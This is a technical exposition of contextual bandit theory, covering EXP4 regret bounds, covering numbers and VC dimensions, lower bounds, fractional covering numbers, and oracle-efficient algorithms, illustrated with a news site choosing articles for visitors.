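Suppose the site can choose between three classes of policies, whose best policies get clicks from 6%, 8% and 8.3% of visitors. The first class contains the ten policies that each always show one article, the second contains the policies that use two facts, and the third contains the policies that use three facts (about 1.1 × 10^11 policies). Subtracting the EXP4 bound per visitor from these rates gives the click rate that EXP4 guarantees on average with each class.

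| Visitors | Same article | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | **3.9%** | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| 1 million | 5.3% | **6.3%** | 6.0% |
| 10 million | 5.8% | 7.5% | **7.6%** |

Each class has the best guarantee for one run length. The site couldn't make this table in advance, since it doesn't know the three click rates. It can calculate only how much a larger class adds to the regret bound.

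### Infinite classes

In the earlier class of age limits, visitors above the limit see politics and the others see sports. If the limit can be any real number, the class is infinite, and so is log|Π|. But two limits that are close together give the same article to almost everyone, so a finite set of limits is nearly as good as the full class.

An α-cover is a finite set of policies such that every policy in Π agrees with some member of the set on all but a fraction α of contexts. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average rewards of the two policies differ by at most α. If the smallest cover has N(α) members, running EXP4 on it gives

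expected regret ≤ √(2·A·T·log N(α)) + α·T,

where the comparison is with the policy in Π that has the highest average reward. For age limits, about 1/α of them are enough if they are evenly spaced in the ranking of visitors by age. With 100,000 visitors and two articles, 1,000 limits give a bound of 1,660 + 100 clicks, and 100,000 limits give 2,150 + 1. The exact spacing hardly matters because its effect on the first term is logarithmic.

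This cover depends on the distribution of ages, which the site may not know. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures the size of a class in a way that does not depend on the distribution. For two actions, it is the largest number of contexts on which the policies in Π produce every possible combination of actions. The age rules have VC dimension 1 because they can choose either article for a single visitor, but no rule shows politics to the younger of two visitors and sports to the older. As *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2017) explains, the VC dimension is finite exactly when the covering number grows no faster than some power of 1/α, whatever the contexts are.

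The policies in a class with VC dimension d can behave in at most (en/d)^d different ways on n contexts. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* uses this bound to handle infinite classes. For d = 10 and 100,000 contexts, the logarithm of the bound is about 102, compared with 69,000 for the class of all possible rules.

The Natarajan dimension extends this to more than two actions. It is the largest d for which we can choose d contexts, and two different actions for each, so that every way of picking one of the two actions in each context is matched by some policy in Π. *Model selection for contextual bandits* (2019) uses a bound by which the logarithm of the number of different behaviours on n contexts is at most d·log(e·n·(A + 1)²/(2d)). With ten actions, d = 10 and 100,000 contexts, the bound is about 143.

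An algorithm can use these facts without knowing the distribution. In the two-action version from *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, the learner first plays at random for m rounds and records the contexts. It then groups policies that choose the same actions on those contexts, keeps one from each group, and runs exponential weights on these representatives for the remaining rounds.

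If two policies disagree on a fraction α of all contexts, the chance that they agree on m random ones is at most e^(−αm). An argument like the union bound, applied to pairs of policies, shows that with probability close to 1 every policy disagrees with its representative on a fraction of at most about C/m of all contexts, where C = 2d·log(eT/d) + log(3/δ). The random rounds lose at most m clicks, and the approximation loses at most about T·C/m. These bounds are equal at m = √(T·C), the recommended value. For d = 10, T = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, that is about 4,600 rounds. EXP4-IX can replace the exponential-weights method, and *Model selection for contextual bandits* combines EXP4-IX with the same grouping for Natarajan classes.

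For sample complexity, the preparation takes fewer contexts. In their 2024 paper on fast rates, Erez and colleagues show that order (d·log A·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε contexts are enough to build a finite class in which every policy in Π has a counterpart that differs from it on at most a fraction ε/2 of contexts. The logarithm of that class's size is at most d·log(e·m/d) + 2d·log A, where m is the number of contexts used. For 1,000 labels, d = 10 and ε = 0.01, this bound is about 230, if we ignore the constant in m. This construction lets d replace log|Π| in the later bound for sparse rewards.

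But a single dimension doesn't always determine the sample complexity. Zhang and colleagues study classification with right-or-wrong feedback where some policy is always right. They construct two classes that have the same values for three such dimensions, all of order n. When δ is about e^(−n), one class needs order n/ε rounds and the other needs order n²/ε.

### Contexts chosen by an adversary

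The grouping argument requires random contexts. *Efficient Algorithms for Adversarial Contextual Learning* (2016) proves that if an adversary chooses the contexts, there is a class of VC dimension 1 for which no learner can achieve regret that grows more slowly than T, even if it sees the rewards of both actions.

The age rules show why. Let age be any number between 0 and 100. The adversary first presents a visitor aged 50 and gives the reward to whichever article the learner is less likely to show. If that article was politics, the limit must be below 50, so the next visitor is 25. Otherwise the next visitor is 75. The adversary continues this way, halving the range of possible limits in every round. The learner earns at most ½ per round on average, but some age limit is right every time, so the regret is at least T/2.

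With a finite class, this strategy soon runs out of policies. If there are 2^20 possible limits, the adversary can halve the range only 20 times. A bound in terms of log|Π| can therefore hold for any sequence of contexts, unlike a bound in terms of the VC dimension.

Adversarial rewards are less of a problem if the contexts are random. For two actions and full feedback, *Oracle-Efficient Online Classification with Stochastic Inputs and Adversarial Outputs* (2026) bounds the regret by order log² T · √(T·d·log(1 + T/d)), where d is the VC dimension.

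### Classes that grow with the number of rounds

A longer run allows a finer cover, which makes the class Π larger. Foster and colleagues (2022) show that their condition on the decision-estimation coefficient for regret of order T^b, with b < 1, remains valid when Π grows with T, provided that log|Π| is at most of order T^q for some q < 1.

For ordinary bandits, the regret bound is √(2·A·T·log|Π|). If log|Π| = T^q, the bound is of order √A·T^((1+q)/2), which grows more slowly than T when q < 1. At q = ½ and T = 100,000, the class can have about 10^137 members. The class of all rules is too large if every round brings a new context, because then log|Π| = T·log A, which corresponds to q = 1.

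Suppose the age limit may vary with the hour of the visit, but only at a limited rate. The logarithm of the covering number is then of order 1/α instead of log(1/α). Up to constants, the two terms of the regret bound for a cover are √(T/α) and α·T, which are equal at α = T^(−1/3). This gives log|Π| of order T^(1/3) and regret of order T^(2/3).

### Policies, reward functions and models

A designer can also start from a set F of hypotheses about the rewards instead of a set of policies. Each hypothesis is a function that gives an average reward for every context and action. Levy and Mansour (2026), in *Optimal Regret for Policy Optimization in Contextual Bandits*, divide work on contextual bandits into these two streams and report regret bounds of the same form for both, √(A·T·log|Π|) and √(A·T·log|F|) up to logarithmic factors. The second bound assumes realizability, meaning that F contains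 the true average reward function. Using a class M of models requires a stronger assumption, because each model specifies the whole distribution of the observation and one of them must be the true one.

| Class | What a member specifies | Assumption about rewards | Logarithm for A actions without contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Π | an action for every context | none beyond the range [0, 1] | log A |
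| F | the average reward of every action | F contains the true averages | order A |
| M | the distribution of every observation | M contains the true distribution | order A |

The last column ignores further logarithmic factors. To see where the difference comes from, suppose there are ten articles, no contexts, and click rates in whole percentages from 0 to 100. There are 101^10 possible sets of click rates (logarithm about 46), but only ten articles to choose from (logarithm about 2.3). In general, each model determines one reward function, and each reward function determines a best policy, given some rule for ties. If we build F from M and Π from F in this way, then log|Π| ≤ log|F| ≤ log|M|.

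*The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (Foster, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) uses the bandit example to compare the resulting regret bounds. The decision-estimation coefficient is of order A/γ in both cases. The regret bound is the square root of the product of A, T and the logarithm, which gives A·√T with log|M| and √(A·T·log A) with log|Π|. For 1,000 actions and a million rounds, the first bound is a million, which is useless, while the second is about 83,000. A learner can find the best action without accurate estimates for all the bad ones. A cover of the decisions therefore needs only one nearly optimal decision for every model in M, whereas a cover of M must approximate each model's observations under every decision. According to the paper, a cover of M can be arbitrarily larger than a cover of the decisions.

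A designer who knows a lot about the rewards may still be able to write down an F much smaller than any policy class they would otherwise have chosen. The saving then comes from the assumption, which rules out most policies in advance. The policies that are best for some function in F would form an equally small class.

Reward functions have a real advantage when the class is infinite and the contexts can arrive in any order. Suppose the average reward is the inner product of a known feature vector and an unknown vector θ, both with d coordinates and length at most 1. Foster and Rakhlin show that (1 + 2/α)^d vectors are enough to approximate every possible θ so closely that no predicted reward changes by more than α, in any context. With α = 1/T, d = 10 and 100,000 rounds, the logarithm of this number is about 122. A small change in θ can still change which action looks best, as a small change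 in the age limit could. But this happens only when the two actions have nearly equal predicted rewards, so the mistake costs little. The adversary in the age example relied on a full click being at stake on either side of the limit. (The other advantage is computational, because the learner can fit reward functions by regression.)

The disadvantage is that the guarantee depends on realizability. Suppose every function in F gives an article the same click rate on all days, but all the true rates double at weekends. The ranking of the articles doesn't change, so the best policy may well be one derived from a function in F. The log|F| bound no longer applies, because no function in F is correct, but a log|Π| bound still applies to that policy.

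Outside ordinary bandits, a regret bound with a smaller logarithm can still be larger. In a decision process with seven states, ten actions and episodes of six steps, a policy chooses one of ten actions in each of 42 combinations of state and step, so log|Π| is about 97. A model specifies 2,940 transition probabilities, so log|M| is in the thousands even for a coarse grid of values. But the bound with log|Π| uses the decision-estimation coefficient of all mixtures of models, which can be of order 10^6/γ because of the combination lock. If the process is the same in every episode, the bound with log|M| can use the coefficient of the original class, which is polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and steps.

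## Can the logarithm be improved or removed?

For the class of A policies that ignore the context, the bounds for EXP4 and ExO+ are of order √(A·T·log A), but the best possible regret is of order √(A·T), so the logarithm is unnecessary. For large classes, even the best possible regret includes a logarithmic factor. Researchers did not establish exactly which logarithm is needed until 2025, although EXP4 appeared in 2002.

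### From log|Π| to log(|Π|/A)

*Multiarmed Bandits With Limited Expert Advice* (Kale, 2013) reduced the regret bound to 4·√(A·T·log(8|Π|/A)) for classes with at least A policies. When there are fewer policies than actions, |Π| replaces A and the regret is of order √(|Π|·T). Kale's algorithm uses the same kind of loss estimates as EXP4, but a policy's share falls as a power of its estimated loss instead of exponentially.

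Cesa-Bianchi, Eldowa and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Bandits with Expert Advice*, give a short proof for an essentially equivalent method. It chooses the shares s(π) that minimise η times the total estimated loss plus the regulariser

(1 − Σ_π s(π)^(1−ν))/ν,

where ν is a number between 0 and 1. As ν approaches 0, this becomes the negative entropy and the method becomes EXP4. At ν = ½ it is, apart from a constant, the square-root regulariser that removed the logarithm for plain bandits. A standard analysis gives

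expected regret ≤ |Π|^ν/(ν·η) + (η/(2(1−ν)))·E[Σ_t Σ_π s_t(π)^(1+ν)·ℓ̂_t(π)²].

As in the proof for EXP4, we group the policies by the action they recommend. The shares in the group for action a add up to w_t(a), so their powers s_t(π)^(1+ν) add up to at most w_t(a)^(1+ν). The squared estimate contributes at most 1/w_t(a) on average. Each round therefore adds at most Σ_a w_t(a)^ν, which is largest when all actions are equally likely and then equals A^(1−ν). With the best η,

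expected regret ≤ √(2·A·T·(|Π|/A)^ν / (ν·(1−ν))).

If |Π| = A, the power (|Π|/A)^ν is 1, and ν = ½ gives √(8·A·T). For larger classes, ν = 1/log(|Π|/A) makes the power equal to e, so the regret is of order √(A·T·log(|Π|/A)).

The improvement is small for most classes. Once |Π| is at least A², log(|Π|/A) is at least half of log|Π|, so the rate changes by a factor of at most √2. The constants in the bounds can outweigh this improvement. For ten articles, a million policies and 100,000 visitors, the new bound is about 8,280 clicks, while the EXP4 bound is 5,260. With 1,000 actions and 1,000 policies, the new bound is lower, at 2.8·√(A·T) against 3.7·√(A·T).

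### Lower bounds

Until 2016, the best lower bound was of order √(A·T) + √(T·log|Π|), in which the number of actions and the logarithm appear in separate terms instead of being multiplied together. Seldin and Lugosi then raised it to order √(A·T·log|Π|/log A).

A bound of this form follows from splitting the run into n blocks of T/n rounds, with an unrelated bandit problem in each. *Minimax Optimal Algorithms for Adversarial Bandit Problem with Multiple Plays* (2019) uses this argument for learners that play several actions at once. In each block, the regret against the best action is at least of order √(A·T/n), which adds up to √(n·A·T) over the run. To guarantee that some policy plays the best action in every block, the class needs one policy for each of the A^n ways of assigning actions to blocks, so n = log|Π|/log A.

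Chase and colleagues refuted Seldin and Lugosi's conjecture that no better lower bound was possible. If |Π| ≥ 2A and T ≥ A·log(|Π|/A), for every learner there is an adversary that causes regret of order √(A·T·log(|Π|/A)), which matches Kale's upper bound. In shorter runs, the worst-case regret is of order T. For ten articles and a million policies, about 115 visitors are enough to meet the condition on T.

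### One special policy among many

In the proof, the adversary divides the actions into k ≈ A/2 pairs and the policies into k batches of n ≈ 2|Π|/A. The policies in each batch recommend only the two actions of one pair, and in every round exactly one of those two actions earns a reward.

Ordinary policies choose between their two actions by coin flips, so they are right half the time. One batch may contain a special policy that is right with probability ½ + ε. A spare action has an average reward of ½ + ε/2, which makes it the best choice if no batch has a special policy.

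Suppose first that there is only one batch. The reward of either action reveals the reward of the other, so the learner finds out how all n policies did. After m rounds, the special policy has about ε·m more correct choices than average. But the luckiest of n ordinary policies has about √(½·m·log n) more. The special policy stands out only when the first number exceeds the second, which happens at

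m = log n / (2ε²).

With 200,000 policies and ε = 0.05, that is about 2,440 rounds. The formal proof compares the distribution of everything the learner sees when there is a special policy with the distribution when there is none. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two is at most ((1 + 4ε²)^m − 1)/n. The division by n arises because the learner doesn't know which policy might be special, and it keeps the divergence small until m is of order log n/ε².

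Playing an action from one pair reveals nothing about the other pairs, so the learner has to test the batches one at a time. If a learner could find the special batch after spending too few rounds on some batch, we could use it to solve the one-batch problem faster than is possible, by simulating the other batches with coin flips. The learner therefore has to tell n policies apart in each of the k batches, which takes on the order of k·log n/ε² rounds in total.

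The adversary now chooses ε so small that T rounds are not enough. Setting k·log n/ε² equal to T gives ε = √(k·log n/T). A learner that has not found the special batch loses about ε per round, so its regret is of order

ε·T = √(k·T·log n),

which is of order √(A·T·log(|Π|/A)).

With eleven articles and a million policies, there are five batches of 200,000. For 100,000 visitors, the last formula gives about 2,470 clicks, but the proof multiplies this by a constant of 1/100,000, so it guarantees only about 0.02 clicks. The theorem determines how regret grows, but it gives no useful lower bound at this scale.

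### Why the adversary reacts to the learner

A learner normally sees all the recommendations before it acts. If every policy used a new coin flip in every round, the learner could choose to play in a batch where its leading candidates disagreed. Its visits could then be more informative than the one-batch calculation allows.

To prevent this, Chase and colleagues' adversary redraws a batch's recommendations only after the learner plays one of that batch's two actions. The learner therefore gains nothing by waiting for more informative recommendations, and each visit to a batch is equivalent to a new round of the one-batch problem. This strategy requires the adversary to react to the learner's choices.

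Earlier proofs restricted the learner instead. *On the Minimax Regret for Contextual Linear Bandits and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ito, 2024) introduced these batches of policies and proved the same lower bound for learners that pick a policy before they see any recommendations. EXP4 and Kale's algorithm can do this by drawing a policy at random according to the shares and then following it. ExO+ cannot, because it needs every policy's recommendations to set up its minimax problem. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved the bound under a slightly stronger restriction, in which the learner afterwards sees only the recommendations of policies that could have led to the action played.

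Ito's adversary fixes everything in advance, and Chase and colleagues conjecture that it also works against unrestricted learners. Without a proof, the best lower bound for unrestricted learners against this kind of adversary is still Seldin and Lugosi's, which leaves a possible gap of up to √(log A).

### Classes that are easier than their size suggests

The lower bound applies to the hardest class of a given size, and many classes are easier. For the class of all rules on n contexts, Kale's bound is of order √(n·A·T·log A) when n ≥ 2. A learner that runs a separate optimal bandit algorithm for each context has regret of order √(n·A·T), the best possible for this class. With 1,000 actions, the extra factor of √(log A) in Kale's bound is about 2.6.

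The policies may also agree most of the time. Let D be the number of different actions that the policies recommend in a round, minus one, averaged over the run. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues give an algorithm with regret of order

√(D·T·(1 + log(|Π|/max{D, 1}))),

plus a term of order log|Π|. It adjusts to D during the run and doesn't need to know it in advance. If all policies agree for nine visitors out of ten and recommend all ten articles for the tenth, then D is 0.9, whereas the worst-case bound contains the factor 10. Here the logarithm remains, but the number of actions has almost no effect.

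Structure in the rewards can help far more. Ito studies the case where contexts are drawn from a known distribution and average losses are linear in d known features, with hidden coefficients that may change in every round. For long enough runs, the regret against the best of all rules is of order √(d·T·log A), which does not grow with the number of contexts once there are at least d of them. With ten features, ten articles and the million-odd visitor profiles, d·log A is about 23, while the corresponding quantity in the EXP4 bound, A·log|Π|, is about 24 million.

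### The fractional covering number

Chen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction*, introduce a measure of size that depends on how many of the decisions are good. A decision can be a single action or a whole policy, and one fixed model from a known class generates the observations. Before seeing any data, choose a distribution p over decisions. Under each model, a random draw from p has some probability of being within ε of the best decision. The fractional covering number is the inverse of this probability, for the best p and the worst model:

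N_frac(ε) = min over p of max over M of 1 / P(a draw from p is within ε of the best under M).

For A actions with arbitrary rewards, choosing uniformly at random picks the best action with probability 1/A, so N_frac is at most A. In the earlier example with 30,000 age limits, if at least a thousand limits are always within ε of the best, then N_frac(ε) is at most 30. Its logarithm is then at most 3.4, compared with 10.3 for the logarithm of 30,000.

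N_frac(ε) can be finite even when there are infinitely many actions. Suppose the actions are the points of a bounded convex region in d dimensions, and the average reward is a concave function with values between 0 and 1. If we shrink the region towards its best point until its width is a fraction ε of the original, concavity ensures that the average reward at every point in the smaller copy is within ε of the best. The copy has a fraction ε^d of the original volume, so log N_frac(ε) ≤ d·log(1/ε), which is about 46 for d = 10 and ε = 0.01. By contrast, Chen and colleagues note that the logarithm of the size of a cover of the models grows exponentially with d.

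This number can replace the class size in Chen and Rakhlin's error bound for groups of policies. Use the best p as the starting weights, and take as the group all decisions within ε of the best under the true model. Their total starting weight is at least 1/N_frac(ε). If V is again the worst minimax value of a round, then with probability at least 1 − δ the regret of the recommendations is at most

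ε·T + V·T + 2γ·(log N_frac(ε) + log(1/δ)).

The term ε·T appears because the comparison is with a nearly optimal decision. Since log N_frac(ε) never exceeds log|Π|, this bound can be much lower than the earlier one.

### Why its bounds are exponentially far apart

The fractional covering number N_frac alone also gives upper and lower bounds on the number of rounds needed to find a good action. *A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Stochastic Noisy Bandits* (Hanneke and Wang, 2024) proves both bounds in a few lines, using the inverse of N_frac.

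The upper bound comes from an algorithm that first draws N_frac(ε/2)·log(2/δ) actions from the best p. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, at least one of them has an average reward within ε/2 of the best action's. The algorithm then tries each drawn action often enough to estimate its average reward to within ε/4, and outputs the one with the highest estimate. This takes on the order of N_frac(ε/2)/ε² rounds, up to logarithmic factors.

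For the lower bound, let all rewards be 0 or 1, and take any learner that succeeds within T rounds with probability at least 1 − δ. Run it, but replace every reward with a fair coin flip. Whatever the true model is, all T coin flips match the rewards it would have produced with probability 2^(−T). The learner's output is therefore within ε of the best with probability at least (1 − δ)·2^(−T) under every model, even though the learner never saw a real reward. Using the distribution of this output as p shows that N_frac(ε) ≤ 2^T/(1 − δ), and so

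T ≥ log₂((1 − δ)·N_frac(ε)).

If N_frac is 2^20, these bounds allow anything from about 20 rounds to more than a million. Hanneke and Wang construct examples throughout this range. In each, exactly one of 2^20 candidate actions has reward 1, and the others have reward 0. The candidates are divided equally among the ends of a binary tree, and each branching point is an extra action that gives a clue. On the path to the good candidate, the average reward of each extra action is 1/3 if the path goes left next and 2/3 if it goes right.

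With one candidate at each end, the learner follows 20 clues, playing each clue action often enough to tell 1/3 from 2/3. With 1,024 candidates at each end, it follows ten clues and then has to search through 1,024 actions. Without any clues, it has to search through all 2^20 actions. N_frac is the same in all three cases because no clue action is nearly optimal. Following the clues requires adapting to earlier rewards, so even with one candidate at each end, a learner that fixes all its plays in advance needs a number of rounds proportional to N_frac.

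The decision-estimation coefficient (DEC) measures this missing part, the difficulty of exploration. Let T_DEC(ε) be the number of rounds that the DEC alone suggests for an average regret of ε per round. For classes that contain all their mixtures and satisfy mild regularity conditions, Chen and colleagues show that the number of rounds needed is at least of the order of the larger of

T_DEC(ε) and log N_frac(2ε),

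and at most of the order of T_DEC(ε)·log N_frac(ε/2), up to logarithmic factors. This reduces the exponential gap to a quadratic one.

The true answer can lie at either end of this range. For linear bandits in d dimensions, T_DEC is of order d/ε² and log N_frac is about d, and the true answer is their product, d²/ε². For plain bandits, T_DEC is of order A/ε² and log N_frac is at most log A. The true answer is A/ε², so the product has the same unnecessary log A factor as the ExO+ bound.

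### Which classes can be learned at all

A class of reward functions is learnable if, for every ε and δ, some finite number of rounds is enough to find an action within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ, whichever function in the class is the true one. The two short proofs above establish Hanneke and Wang's theorem that, under arbitrary noise that keeps rewards between 0 and 1, a class is learnable if and only if N_frac(ε) is finite for every ε > 0. The same condition determines whether regret can grow more slowly than T. Chen and colleagues prove the same characterisation for Gaussian noise.

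For example, suppose one action on an infinite list has reward 1 and all others have reward 0. Any distribution p gives some actions arbitrarily small probability, so N_frac is infinite and the class is not learnable.

The usual DEC does not distinguish learnable classes from unlearnable ones when the noise is arbitrary. Hanneke and Wang calculate a value of ½ both for a learnable class, all reward functions on two actions, and for an unlearnable one, in which one of infinitely many actions has an average reward of ½ and the rest have 0. The DEC compares whole reward distributions, which a learner can't estimate if the noise can take any form. Hanneke and Wang therefore propose a variant that compares only average rewards, and prove that it characterises learnability.

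Noise is essential to these results because it limits what the learner can infer from a single reward. If we add a clue action to the infinite list, with average reward 1/(i + 1) when action i is the good one, then one play of the clue action identifies i when there is no noise. The class is still not learnable with noise, because the learner would have to distinguish infinitely many values that lie closer and closer together. No equally simple condition can cover all noiseless problems. Hanneke and Yang showed in 2023 that for some noiseless classes, the standard axioms of set theory do not determine whether the class is learnable.

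## Can these algorithms be run on large policy classes?

A regret bound measures how many visitors a site needs, but not how long the algorithm takes to run. Exponential weights has a regret bound that grows with log|Π|, but its memory and running time are proportional to |Π| because it stores a separate weight for every policy and updates all of them after every visitor. ExO+ keeps the same weights, so its memory and running time are also proportional to |Π|.

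A class of 2^40 policies has about 1.1 trillion members, but the logarithm of its size is only 27.7. With ten articles and 100,000 visitors, the EXP4 regret bound is about 7,450 clicks. However, storing the weights at eight bytes each takes 8.8 terabytes. A computer that updates a billion weights per second would need 18 minutes for each visitor and about three and a half years for the whole run. Doubling the class would raise the regret bound by about 1% but double both the memory and the time.

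According to Dudik, Hsu and colleagues (2011), in *Efficient Optimal Learning for Contextual Bandits*, time proportional to |Π| is the best one can hope for when the class has no structure. Structure can reduce the computation a lot. In the class of all rules on n contexts, for example, a policy's weight is a product with one factor for each context. The weighted share of policies that choose article a for visitor x then depends only on the estimated losses at x, so EXP4 can store n·A numbers instead of A^n, or about ten million for the million-odd visitor profiles. But this class needs far too much data, and the weights for most useful classes don't factor by context in this way.

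### The extra cost of ExO+

After computing the action distribution w, ExO+ still has to solve its minimax problem. The weight function ξ has 200 values for ten articles and two million for 1,000 labels.

In its original form the problem isn't convex, so a standard solver could get stuck at a poor solution. This is because it contains products of the form q·e^ξ, where q and ξ are both unknown. The product is 0.9 at q = 0.9 and ξ = 0, and 0.74 at q = 0.1 and ξ = 2. At the midpoint, q = 0.5 and ξ = 1, it is 1.36, whereas a convex function could be no higher there than the average of the two ends, 0.82.

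Erez and colleagues use a change of variables from Foster and colleagues to fix this. They write

ξ(b; a, o) = z(b; a, o)/q(a)

and optimise over q and z. The product becomes q·e^(z/q), which is convex in q and z together. In the example, the ends now have z = 0 and z = 0.2, and the value at the midpoint is 0.5·e^(0.2), or 0.61, which is below the average of 0.82. The worst case over models and comparison actions is a maximum of convex functions, so it is convex too.

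Finding that worst case is a separate problem, which Erez and colleagues assume the learner can solve efficiently. It is easy for clicks because, once p, q, ξ and a* are fixed, Γ is linear in the click probabilities, so the adversary's best choice for each article is 0 or 1. With ten comparison articles and ten click probabilities, this takes 100 simple checks. If the click probabilities may add up to at most s, the adversary sets them to 1 for up to s articles that raise Γ the most. Finding the worst case is much harder when an observation is a whole episode of a decision process. If rewards can be any number between 0 and 1, the learner also has to round them to a grid to keep the number of values of ξ finite.

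The output policy also takes a lot of computation to run. For each new visitor, it must solve T minimax problems, which takes about 17 minutes if T = 100,000 and each problem takes a hundredth of a second. The site could instead follow the recommendation of one randomly chosen round, which requires solving only one problem. But it would also need the policy weights from that round, so it would have to either store 100,000 sets of weights or rebuild them from its log.

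Even the Hedge-based method for sparse rewards, which solves no minimax problems, samples policies using a weight for each one in the class. Erez and colleagues state that its running time for a finite class is linear in |Π| and A.

### Searching the class without listing it

Machine learning software routinely searches enormous classes without listing their members, for example when it fits a linear classifier to data. Dudik and colleagues use such software as a subroutine, which they call an optimisation oracle. The oracle takes a list of contexts with a reward for every action and returns the policy in Π with the highest total reward.

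A bandit log contains only one reward per visitor, but importance weighting can estimate the missing rewards, and one oracle call then finds the policy with the highest estimated reward. This is enough for a site that explores uniformly at random in some rounds, but the regret of such methods grows as T^(2/3). Reducing that growth to √T requires choosing the exploration more carefully, which EXP4 does with its weights.

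Dudik and colleagues' simplest algorithm drops policies once their estimates are clearly too low. It explores with a mixture W of the remaining policies, plus a small minimum probability for every action, such that

average over contexts of 1/W(x, π(x)) ≤ 2A for every remaining policy π.

The left-hand side bounds the variance of the estimate for π. Uniform play would give exactly A, so with this mixture the learner can evaluate every plausible policy about as well as under uniform play, while mostly playing actions that some plausible policy recommends. A suitable mixture exists by a minimax argument. If an opponent must announce a distribution over policies first, the learner can copy it. Each action then contributes its probability divided by itself, so the total is at most A before allowing for the minimum probability.

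This version still requires a list of the remaining policies and the distribution of contexts. A refined version, RandomizedUCB, keeps all policies, uses past contexts in place of the distribution, and finds the mixture with the oracle. Its running time depends on log|Π| instead of |Π|, but the number of oracle calls in round t can be of order t^5·A^4, up to logarithmic factors. With ten articles, that is about 10^19 calls for the thousandth visitor.

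Agarwal, Hsu and colleagues (2014), in *Taming the Monster*, reduced the number of calls to something practical. Let Q(a|x) be the probability of action a in context x, and let μ be the minimum probability of any action. Their algorithm looks for a mixture in which every policy satisfies

average over past contexts of 1/Q(π(x)|x) ≤ 2A + (estimated regret of π)/(100μ).

The condition requires accurate estimates for good policies but is looser for policies that already look bad. The algorithm builds the mixture one policy at a time.

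1. For every past visitor x and every action a, add a bonus of 100μ/Q(a|x) to the estimated reward.
2. Call the oracle on these altered data. The policy it returns is the one that violates the condition most, if any does.
3. Increase the weight of that policy and return to step 1. Stop when even this policy satisfies the condition.

If the mixture puts too much weight on policies with poor estimates, the algorithm also scales all the weights down and assigns the remaining weight to the policy with the best estimate. Each pass adds at most one policy, so the mixture stays small enough to store.

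Agarwal and colleagues let the site rebuild the mixture only after 1, 2, 4, 8 visitors and so on, instead of for every visitor. The total number of calls is then of order √(A·T/log(|Π|/δ)), up to logarithmic factors. For 2^40 policies, ten articles, 100,000 visitors and δ = 0.01, their explicit bounds add up to about 3,000 calls over 17 updates. The regret is of the same order as EXP4's, again up to logarithmic factors.

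These counts leave out the time the oracle takes. Finding the best policy exactly can be hard even for simple classes, such as linear rules with two actions, for which it is NP-hard in general. Dudik and colleagues suggest logistic regression and support vector machines, which solve an easier convex problem instead, but the regret bounds assume an exact answer.

Both methods also need stochastic data, because they check their conditions on past contexts. If an adversary can change the contexts, past ones reveal little about the next visitor. Dudik and colleagues note that against an adversary, computation generally grows in proportion to |Π| even when the learner sees all the rewards.

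### Predicting rewards instead of comparing policies

Learners that use a class F of reward functions can search it by regression, that is, by fitting a function to observed rewards. For linear functions, least squares has an explicit solution. But this approach again requires realizability.

SquareCB, which Foster and Rakhlin introduced in 2020, combines regression with inverse gap weighting, the rule used earlier to bound the decision-estimation coefficient of ordinary bandits. The regression program's predictions for the current visitor now take the place of the reference model. If g(a) is again the gap to the best article, every article except the best-looking one gets the probability

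p(a) = 1/(A + κ·g(a)),

and the best-looking article gets the rest. The parameter κ controls how quickly exploration falls as the gap grows. Suppose κ = 1,000 and the predicted click rates are 8% for one article, 7.5% for another and 3% for the other eight. The site then shows the first article to 80% of such visitors, the second to 6.7% and each of the others to 1.7%. After observing whether the visitor clicks, it updates the regression.

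The formula takes a few operations per article, whatever the size of F. In the earlier example with 100 features from a trained network, the 1,000 weights take up only two kilobytes, although they have 2^16,000 possible settings. Without such structure, fitting an arbitrary list of 2^40 functions means going through the whole list.

SquareCB needs an online regression oracle that predicts well even if an adversary chooses the contexts. Levy and Mansour state that SquareCB's regret is of order √(A·T·R), up to logarithms, where R is the regret of the oracle's predictions. In 2020 Simchi-Levi and Xu showed that ordinary least squares on the past data is enough when the contexts are random. Their algorithm also uses inverse gap weighting, but refits the regression function only about log T times. The rule for choosing actions stays fixed between refits, so the data collected in each of these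 periods are independent draws and standard regression guarantees apply.

Levy and Mansour's algorithm replaces inverse gap weighting with exponential weights over the A actions. It refits a loss function f_k by least squares in every round k and subtracts an exploration bonus from the predicted loss of each action. For context x the bonus is

min{1, (β/2)/(1 + π_1(a|x) + … + π_{k−1}(a|x))},

where π_i(a|x) is the probability with which the policy of round i would have chosen a for this visitor. The sum is the expected number of times the learner would have played a if the same visitor had come in every earlier round. An action with a small sum gets a large bonus.

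The algorithm has to replay all earlier rounds to compute these probabilities for each new visitor, so its running time grows as T². For 100,000 visitors, it makes about five billion updates of the action probabilities. It also has to store every past function. In return, the probabilities change gradually, and the algorithm doesn't need a schedule to limit how often they change.

The recommended bonus is very conservative. With ten articles, 100,000 visitors, 2^40 functions and δ = 0.01, β is about 4,800, which keeps every bonus at 1 for roughly the first 24,000 visitors. All estimated losses are 0 during that time, so the site shows articles uniformly at random.

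| Method | How it searches the class | Contexts | Rewards | Oracle calls in T rounds, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXP4 | lists all policies | any | any | none |
| Dudik and colleagues | best policy on given data | random | any fixed distribution | T^5, if it updates rarely |
| Agarwal and colleagues | best policy on given data | random | any fixed distribution | √(A·T/log(\|Π\|/δ)) |
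| Foster and Rakhlin | online regression | any order | F contains the true averages | T |
| Simchi-Levi and Xu | least squares | random | F contains the true averages | log T |
| Levy and Mansour | least squares | random | F contains the true averages | T, plus order T² updates |

### Contextual partial monitoring

In October 2026, Balagopalan and colleagues extended the regression approach to partial monitoring. Their algorithm estimates the probability of each outcome given the context. It requires random outcomes and a class that contains the true model.

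To avoid solving a minimax problem in every round, Balagopalan and colleagues replace its objective with

estimated extra loss + (1/γ)·coverage.

The numerator of the coverage term is the squared error that a wrong outcome model causes in the loss difference between the played and comparison distributions. The denominator measures how detectable the model's error would be from the signals. The term is large if an error could change the loss difference a lot but barely affect the signals.

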